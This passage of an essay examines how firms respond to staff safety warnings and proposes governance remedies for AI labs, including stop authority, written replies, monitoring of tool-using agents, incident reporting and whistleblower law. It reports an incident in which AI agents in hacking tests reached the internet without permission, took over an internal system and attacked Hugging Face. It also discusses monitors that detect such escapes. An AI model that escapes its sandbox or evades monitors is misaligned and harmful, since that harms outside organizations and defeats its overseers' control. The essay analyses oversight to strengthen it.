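Fewer justifications address the specific warning. Musk's statement that eye tracking was ineffective would do so if it were true. Zuckerberg's complaint about missing data and Uber's tablet partly addressed the warnings they received, while OpenAI's release date and Meta's remark that its critics were busy did not.

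On whether any finding would have changed the outcome, the cases fall into three groups:

- **Evidence or objections changed some decisions, or would have:** the Challenger managers, Uber, Meta (in all three of its cases) and OpenAI (over GPT-4o and its agent tests). Their justifications do not meet the definition of a rationalization.
- **Probably nothing would have changed the decision:** Beaumont at Google, if Zunger's account is accurate. Rush comes close in his reliance on the alarm.
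- **Nobody outside can tell:** Clarifai, Clearview, Tesla, Bard, Bing and the AI labs' case for racing.

But this question is too easy to pass, since Uber and OpenAI both pass it even though Uber restored the second operator, and OpenAI stopped its tests, only after serious harm. Checking whether a firm tends to need far more evidence to stop than to continue is more useful than looking for pure rationalization, which is rare and almost impossible to prove from outside.

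### When most objections are wrong

Managers who overrule a warning may have good reason to think that most warnings are mistaken. Suppose that at a hypothetical firm, 20 of 200 launches prove harmful. Staff object to 16 of the harmful launches and 54 of the harmless ones, so 54 of their 70 warnings are mistaken.

| | Staff object | Staff don't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
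| Harmless | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

In this example, a launch has a 10 percent chance of being harmful before the staff say anything. That chance rises to 16/70, or about 23 percent, if they object, and falls to 4/130, or about 3 percent, if they don't. The staff are good judges, since harm is more than seven times as likely after an objection as after silence, but 54 of their 70 objections are still wrong.

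A manager who overrules every objection will therefore be right 77 percent of the time, and may sincerely conclude that the staff exaggerate. Whether the manager should overrule them depends on how the loss from a pause compares with the loss from a harmful launch. Suppose a pause loses 1 unit and always lets the firm find and fix the fault, while a harmful launch loses 10. Pausing after every objection would lose 70 units and prevent a loss of 160. Pausing the other 130 launches as well would lose another 130 and prevent a loss of only 40. In this example, the firm should pause whenever staff object, even though most of the pauses will be unnecessary.

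If a harmful launch did only 3 units of harm, the same pauses would prevent 48 units of harm but cause 70 units of loss, and the manager would be right to overrule the warnings. The pauses are worthwhile only if a harmful launch does more than 70/16, or about 4.4, times as much harm as a pause. Cancelling the products is much harder to justify than pausing them, because the firm would also give up 54 harmless products, some of them valuable.

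If the firm overrules all 70 objections, reporters and courts will find the 16 disasters that staff had predicted, but nobody will write about the 54 warnings that came to nothing. The staff will seem to the public to have always been right, while managers will remember being right about three times out of four.

The 16 famous warnings are not enough to judge how seriously to take the next one, because they don't show how often staff objected to launches that proved harmless. If staff had objected to only 10 of the 180 harmless launches, a launch that drew an objection would have a 62 percent chance of causing harm. If they had objected to all 180, the chance would be about 8 percent, slightly lower than for launches overall.

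NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark* (2026) covers internal complaints in general, drawing on 2.37 million reports made at 4,052 organizations in 2025. The median organization substantiated 44 percent of its reports. The rate was 83 percent for reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property. Both rates are far higher than the 23 percent in the example, but most of the reports concern workplace conduct that has already happened, which is easier to confirm than a forecast about a product. The organizations also decided for themselves which reports were substantiated.

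### Why staff stay silent

The example assumes that worried staff always speak up. If half of them, at random, keep quiet instead, the firm hears 8 correct objections and 27 mistaken ones. An objection still means a 23 percent chance of harm, but silence is much less reassuring, because 12 of the 165 launches without an objection are now harmful. That raises the risk after silence from 3 percent to 7 percent.

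Half of employees who witness misconduct don't report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies. Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, says that 59 percent of those who would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation.

That fear has some basis. In the Global Business Ethics Survey, 46 percent of people worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, according to Jaeger. The figure was the same in 2020 and 2023. One edition of the survey covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. But NAVEX found that organizations substantiated only 16 percent of retaliation complaints. Employees may mistake ordinary criticism for retaliation, and employers may be reluctant to find against their own managers,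 so the true rate could be far from both figures.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 13 percent received death threats. Half made their first report to someone outside the organization, and more than 80 percent made their last report to an outsider. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the lists contain only people whose reports had some effect, so their sample resembles the 16 famous warnings. Such lists would rarely include someone whose manager listened at the first meeting.

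Senior people also keep quiet about their concerns. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43 percent of board members said they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19 percent of employees. Board members may see more misconduct, so the comparison doesn't prove that they are less willing to speak up.

Surveys like these depend on people admitting what they hid. An experiment by Chassang, González-Torres, Heath and a colleague (2023) gets closer to measuring what people hide. They worked with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh to question workers by phone about harassment. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of survey techniques.

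One technique, hard garbling, automatically records a random share of the answers as complaints, whatever the workers said, so a manager who sees a complaint can't tell whether the worker made it. Researchers can still work out the overall rate. If the computer turns a share g of all answers into complaints, and a share r end up recorded as complaints, the share of workers who really complained is (r − g)/(1 − g). For example, if g is 20 percent and r is 24 percent, 5 percent of workers really complained.

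Under direct questioning, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 percent sexual harassment and 9.9 percent threats. Garbling, which gave workers deniability, raised these rates to roughly 6, 7 and 14 percent, increases of 290, 271 and 45 percent. Building rapport with the workers and removing the names of their teams from the answers made no significant difference. Direct questions therefore missed most of the physical and sexual harassment, the most sensitive subjects, that workers were willing to report under garbling.

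Garbling would help less with product safety. It suits a yes-or-no question asked of a large workforce, whereas Miller's email was useful because it gave collision figures and proposed remedies. A randomly generated complaint couldn't include such details, and only a few people could have written the email.

Protection from retaliation may also not be enough to make people speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis, reports an average correlation of −0.15 between how much employees speak up and how much they hold back, so one accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The same person may raise many small problems and conceal a serious one. Speaking up was more closely related to whether employees thought it would have an effect, and holding back to whether they felt safe. A firm that promises protection but never acts on warnings could therefore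 have employees who feel safe but see no point in speaking up.

Software engineers have often learned which objections have an effect. Widder and colleagues found that firms readily fixed bugs but seldom gave up a product or a line of business. When one engineer reported a fault in a crane-safety simulation, his colleagues investigated thoroughly and corrected it. When he objected on another project that rounding map coordinates could deny people flood insurance, the client said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him. An engineer at a payday lender thought objecting was futile because it would have meant asking the founders to close the business. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so their accounts show how objections fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

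Another of the engineers persuaded his managers to replace a plan to identify strangers' faces with one to check whether two photographs showed the same person. He had ethical concerns, but he argued partly that the team was too small for the harder task. A firm could easily record a successful warning like this as a staffing decision.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 123 who saw ethical issues in their software, 75 felt their opinions on these issues were valued. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Women were more likely than men to raise such issues with senior colleagues.

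Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley what they would do if pressured to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could also be used for surveillance. Seventy-four percent said they would build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior. The sample was not fully representative, and because the question was hypothetical, some developers may have overestimated their willingness to object. Others may reasonably have thought the security feature worth building.

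Many of them may also underestimate how much support they would have. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, found that respondents often underestimated how many peers shared their ethical concerns. Most students with concerns about a company would still apply to it, and they relied heavily on the moral disengagement that Bandura described. If employees make the same mistake about their colleagues, a whole team can stay silent because each member feels alone in their concerns.

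Evidence about AI firms is thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing shares. But the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the share who kept quiet about a danger could be smaller.

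*Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has been running an anonymous survey of staff at six leading developers, but appears not to have published the results as of early December 2026.

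### Differences that limit comparison

Founders had unusual power in several of the cases. Zuckerberg overruled senior managers who agreed with one another about the filters, and Rush could fire the people who inspected his submersible. At Google, by contrast, privacy staff who did not report to Beaumont could cut off Dragonfly's data. A procedure that works at a firm with independent reviewers may not work at one where everyone answers to the founder. Large firms can have this problem too. Miklian and Hoelscher found that 81 percent of developers thought their chief executive's or founder's beliefs influenced the products at least a fair amount, and the share was slightly higher in large firms than in start-ups.

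The cases also differ in what a firm could undo. Launching first and correcting later might be sensible for a photo filter aimed at adults but reckless for a submersible, even if the warnings about each were equally likely to be right.

In most cases the harm fell on people outside the firm, so the firm had less to gain from pausing than the public did. If a harmful launch does 10 units of harm to the public but only 2 to the firm, pausing after all 70 objections costs the firm 70 units and saves it 32. Its managers would lose money by heeding the objections, although society would gain. Making executives share the danger does not reliably solve this problem, because Rush shared it fully and still misjudged it.

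Some warnings were much more specific than others. Lochridge listed 26 components, while OpenAI's testers could say only that the model felt slightly off. Suppose that 10 of the 16 correct objections in the example identify a particular fault, but only 9 of the 54 mistaken ones do. The chance of harm is then 53 percent after a specific objection and about 12 percent after a vague one, barely above the original 10 percent. Real warnings may not divide so neatly into specific and vague, and a broad warning can still be specific. Zunger objected to a whole product, but he could say exactly how the Chinese police might use it to find people.

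## What the cases imply for governing AI labs

David Lochridge, Robbie Miller and the two OpenAI employees all took their warnings to people who could have acted on them. An easier way to raise concerns would have done little to help, because the executives they wrote to were also responsible for the dives, the test miles or the release date. The more promising remedies for AI labs change who decides how to respond to a warning, or attach greater consequences to ignoring it.

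### Someone who can stop the work

Whoever has stop authority, the power to halt a launch, a test or a training run, should not stand to gain from going ahead. If Lochridge had been able to ground Titan, OceanGate would have had to test the hull before anyone dived in it. But Rush could fire him, and did within days. A firm with a dominant founder therefore also has to protect the job of whoever has this authority, perhaps by letting only independent directors remove them.

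Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations but has no power to stop anything, because the company's leadership "can approve or reject" what the group recommends. A committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on September 28, 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (华尔街见闻, 2026), each senior leader who reviews a training run can veto it. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Most of them lead research, but this matters less when any one reviewer can stop a run. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines. The veto will do little if the chief executive can overrule it.

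OpenAI has also built a system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. That speed would not have helped on June 27, when the on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the final decision about a model's risks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally requires them only to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. The officer's approval is a real check, but the officer shares the decision with the chief executive, who has the most to gain from a launch.

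The main objection to letting a safety chief stop a launch is that she will do it too often, because people would blame her for a disaster she allowed but seldom for delaying a good product. A time limit would reduce this problem. If a stop lapsed after two weeks unless the board renewed it, a mistaken one would delay the launch by two weeks, and the safety chief could act on a suspicion without proving it first.

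### Answering warnings in writing

A lab could require anyone who rejects a written warning of serious harm to answer it in writing by a set date. The answer would have to address that harm and name a finding that would change the decision. At the hypothetical firm where staff made 70 objections, spending a full day on each answer would take only about a third of one employee's working year.

When a passenger asked Rush what would make him stop diving, the rule would have exposed that he had no criteria. Zuckerberg replied to his staff about beauty filters, but if he had named the study that would persuade him, somebody could have run it. OpenAI's executives would have had to explain what their monitors could see during the tests, and citing a release date would not have been enough.

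Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy, and has promised to investigate each report, record the findings and update the board every quarter. Staff can choose among several recipients, at least one of whom does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the procedure covers only breaches of the policy, and an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no comparable right to an answer.

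OpenAI's guidelines call for a written dissent before a training run. A member of another team looks for holes in the safety argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to object, but it won't catch a worry that only one engineer has, so OpenAI also needs a way for staff to raise concerns unprompted. In September 2026 it began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

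Executives could respond to such a rule by not putting difficult conversations in writing, as Dragonfly's managers reportedly did. A lab can discourage this by requiring the written answer before a launch, so that failing to write it blocks the launch instead of protecting the person responsible.

### Reviewing tests and internal use

Uber's test cars and OpenAI's hacking tests harmed outsiders without a product launch, so a lab can't wait until launch to start its reviews. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mostly monitored employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

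The new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an attack could continue for about an hour after the system detects it. An hour is a long time for hundreds of agents, but far less than the two and a half days they spent attacking Hugging Face. By November the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

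Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that it has such a model. These publications help outsiders see what a lab is building, but a 30-day deadline is too long for them to interrupt a dangerous test.

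The main objection to monitoring is how much computing power it uses. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to what the monitored work uses, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips could do about 17 percent less of that work. A rival that skips the monitoring gains an advantage. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused but Anthropic saw no need to.

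Review also needs a standard for passing. A 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised OpenAI for covering misalignment during internal use but criticized it for generally not specifying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, could supply that standard. OpenAI says that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation are an aspiration for now.

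### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

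Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some protections do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

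Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other labs do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to delay its own until it has a strong safety argument. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed them, and to delay until it can. Neither promise applies when a rival without strong safeguards is close behind, which is the situation the labs' leaders usually describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

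These clauses turn "someone else will do it anyway" from an argument into a rule. In the earlier model, a lab's launch reduces harm only if displacement, p − q, is large enough. OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released its system, when p and q are both 1 and displacement is zero. A less careful launch by OpenAI would then add to the harm, except where it drew customers away from the rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out most such launches if applied strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a launch met it.

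The clauses could also weaken one another. Suppose three labs score 90 out of 100 on safeguards and a newcomer releases a system that scores 50. If all three have a clause like OpenAI's, the condition about rivals would let each drop to 51 and still truthfully claim to be more careful than the newcomer. One reason Anthropic gave for revising its policy was this danger that the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace.

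A lab that considers only the risk its own system adds can also make a large shared risk look small. If five labs each independently run a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. Any one of them can say that withdrawing would reduce the total only to about 7.8 percent. Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain the comparison and admit when the absolute risk is high.

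The labs have a reasonable defence. A promise to stop alone may do no good if others continue, and executives may break it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was at least changing the rule before having to apply it. Conditional promises can also raise standards, because many agreements begin with one side offering to act if the other does.

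A better clause would require an outside body to confirm what the rival had done and would expire after a few months. It would also exclude harms that a rival's conduct does nothing to reduce. For example, no release by Google or a Chinese lab could have made it safer for OpenAI to leave its monitors off during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, most of which dated from 2023, so OpenAI has a chance to narrow the clause.

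### Protection for people who report

Whistleblower laws forbid firms from punishing employees who report certain dangers, and they work best when the reports go to an agency that can investigate them. Lochridge complained to an agency that could examine his firing but not the submersible.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief directors every quarter. Such updates would have been better than the silence that reportedly followed Miller's email.

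The two OpenAI employees might not have qualified. The law covers reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A complaint that nobody is properly watching the tests may not meet that standard. But the law also covers reports that a developer has violated it, and it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who could point to a commitment in the framework that OpenAI had broken would be in a stronger position than one who could only describe a danger.

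The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Firms must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report violations of the Act, though it is unclear how much this would help someone employed in San Francisco.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report security weaknesses or legal violations, and let them go to court if the Department of Labor had not decided their case within 180 days. That deadline matters because part of the same department handled Lochridge's complaint. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

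Labs object that disclosures could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. This is a good reason to direct reports to officials with secure channels, but it doesn't justify threatening people who use those channels. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, which goes further than protecting reports to the authorities.

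### Reporting incidents

An incident-reporting rule requires a firm to report certain events even if no whistleblower comes forward. Other labs can then check for the same fault. A formal report of what OpenAI's staff saw in May might also have reached the leaders who handled the July 5 incident.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to notify an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack meets this definition.

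A 15-day deadline would also have been too slow in July. Applied to the agents' takeover of an internal system on July 5, it would have let OpenAI wait until July 20, a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. The same deadline would have required a report by mid-June on the unauthorized internet access in late May, early enough to help. Reporting small failures therefore does more for prevention than reporting the disasters that most reporting laws target.

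The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. For the July 5 takeover, that deadline would have passed the day before the break-in began, though the code might not cover a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell in Europe.

Reporting incidents can hurt an honest lab, since a lab that looks for incidents and publishes them may appear worse than one that doesn't. Aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for pilots and other crew. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI regulators could treat near misses the same way while keeping penalties for concealment.

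### What California could obtain from OpenAI

California's lawsuit rests on its unfair competition law and its power to end public nuisances. The California Attorney General's Office seeks abatement (an order to remove the danger), an injunction and civil penalties. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 for 80 of them, but a court could count a violation for every person the company misled.

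The court orders would matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to keep monitors running during dangerous tests, preserve the records and let an outsider inspect them. One model is the independent auditor in Meta's settlement with the states, who can communicate directly with the attorneys general. A similar auditor at OpenAI might have learned of the company's July 5 incident before the attack.

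A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Litigation gives the state stronger means of obtaining internal messages, including the employees' emails.

A court order may outlast the technology it was written for. A rule about sandboxes could be obsolete within a year, and engineers might keep following it because lawyers told them to. An order that requires a result, such as detecting a set share of staged escapes, would stay useful longer than one that prescribes a particular tool.

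### When research becomes evidence

Plaintiffs can use this paperwork as evidence against the firm. Zuckerberg saw the same problem with Meta's research when he compared the company with Apple. A firm may respond by doing less research.

Suppose a safety study has a 20 percent chance of finding a serious fault. If it does, fixing the fault saves the public 100 units of harm and saves the firm 30 in future damages. But the finding also helps past victims sue, which costs the firm 50. The public's expected gain is 20, while the firm expects to lose 4, so a firm that cares only about money won't run the study.

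One solution is to shield the study. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the medical records. In the example, a shield that reduced the cost of lawsuits from 50 to below 30 would make the study worthwhile for the firm. But a shield can also hide evidence that victims need. If such a law had covered Meta's Project Mercury, the school districts might never have seen the results.

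The other approach is to require the study and penalize firms that don't do it. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 4. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to minors and mental health every year and to undergo independent audits. Firms can meet such a requirement with a weak study, so regulators or outside researchers need enough access to notice.

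Courts already give firms less reason to remain ignorant of risks when they ask what a firm should have known, as the Los Angeles jury did about Instagram. For AI labs, the best approach is probably to combine a duty to investigate serious risks and share the results with a regulator with narrow legal protection for candid analysis. That protection should not cover raw data, test results or warnings from staff, and a firm that conceals a danger should lose it.

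Labs have a similar incentive to promise less in public, because SB 53 penalizes large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California and EU rules. It leaves practices that go beyond the law to the older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles its legal duties separately. Both companies point out that the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. That is a fair reason for separate documents, but having two makes it harder for staff to know which promises a court would enforce.

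### Agreements to slow down

If each lab fears losing ground by stopping alone, the labs could agree to stop together. OpenAI called for "collective action among frontier labs" alongside government measures in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026. A month earlier, it had said it would work with other labs on voluntary standards with or without government support.

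By late November OpenAI had a more specific plan, which ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open the exact threshold and the pass mark, the parts competitors are most likely to disagree on.

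American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could qualify even if the intentions behind it are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to treat competition itself as the danger.

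Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

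The suit looks hard to win on that evidence alone, because companies can say similar things, and even act alike, without having agreed to anything. It could still make executives more cautious about talking to one another. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

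Caution about a broad antitrust exemption makes sense, since it could let a few rich firms delay newcomers or keep prices high in the name of safety. Labs already have narrower options. They can publish the results of safety research, develop technical standards openly, and ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Antitrust law also generally allows them to lobby jointly for legislation. A law requiring every lab to pass a test before training a larger model would remove the need for an agreement among them, and it would bind even a lab that refused to join one.

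### What the remedies cost

If several reviewers can each veto a run, they will stop more dangerous runs than one reviewer would, but also more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers independently stops 60 percent of dangerous runs and 10 percent of safe ones. Together they would stop about 94 percent of dangerous runs and 27 percent of safe ones. Real reviewers read the same documents and make some of the same mistakes, so both figures would be lower.

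Whether three vetoes are too cautious depends on how much would be lost by stopping. They would be excessive for a small experiment on a weak model but sensible for thousands of agents trained to hack. A lab can avoid paralysis by basing the level of review on what the model can do and whether the lab could undo the damage, and by setting a deadline after which a low-risk experiment goes ahead.

More written warnings and wider access also mean more leaks. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now shares them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable when a document describes how to steal a model. But Google kept Dragonfly secret from privacy staff who could have stopped it. Reviewers should therefore see everything, even if few other people do.

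The hardest problem to notice is a review that has become a formality, like the launch constraint that Mulloy kept waiving at NASA. A lab could count how often its reviews changed anything, although a low number might just mean that teams prepare well. A better check would be to occasionally submit a deliberately flawed safety case and see whether the reviewers catch it. OpenAI's plan to include safety in leaders' performance assessments could also help, if it rewards them for finding problems rather than for reporting few.

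### A decision record

A one-page written record combines several of these remedies. The example below is from a fictional lab that receives a warning like the ones emailed to OpenAI's executives. The role names, dates and figures are made up, except for the 20 percent cost of monitoring, which is OpenAI's estimate.

Good reasons for stopping are easier to choose after the Hugging Face attack than before it, so the record refers only to general signs of trouble. If OpenAI had applied the same triggers to training, it would have stopped the run because of the messages between agents and the unauthorized internet access that its staff saw in May.

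| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | Received April 6, by email, from two engineers on the testing team |
| Harm they fear | Agents in the hacking tests could leave the sandbox and attack outside computers before anyone notices |
| What they ask for | Monitoring of every agent that can use tools, before the next tests |
| Who decides | The head of safety; the manager responsible for the release may give evidence but has no vote |
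| What the lab knows | Its monitors cover the largest training runs but not these tests; the sandbox passed a security check in February |
| What it doesn't know | Whether the new model can escape, since the February check used an older one |
| Cost of agreeing | Nine days to connect the monitors, then about 20 percent more computing power; the release moves from June 1 to June 10 |
| Cost of refusing if the engineers are right | An attack on another organization, which the lab could not undo |
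| Smaller step considered | Monitoring one agent in ten; rejected because any of the other nine could escape unnoticed |
| Decision | April 8: postpone all tests with tools until the monitors work; continue tests without tools |
| Reason | The lab set the release date itself and can move it by nine days |
| Finding that would change the decision | If the monitors miss more than 5 of 50 staged violations, the tests stay on hold; if they miss 5 or fewer, the tests begin on April 17 |
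| What would stop the tests later | An agent reaches the internet, contacts another agent without permission or takes control of an internal system |
| Who can stop them | The safety engineer on call, immediately and without asking a manager |
| Who can restart them | The head of safety, in writing, after staff have found the cause and checked earlier incidents for the same pattern |
| Reply to the engineers | Sent April 8 with this record; one accepts it, and the other wants the tests without tools postponed too |
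| Dissent | The second engineer's note, attached unedited |
| Copies | The board's safety committee and the team running the tests |
| Next review | April 17, or within a day of any stop |
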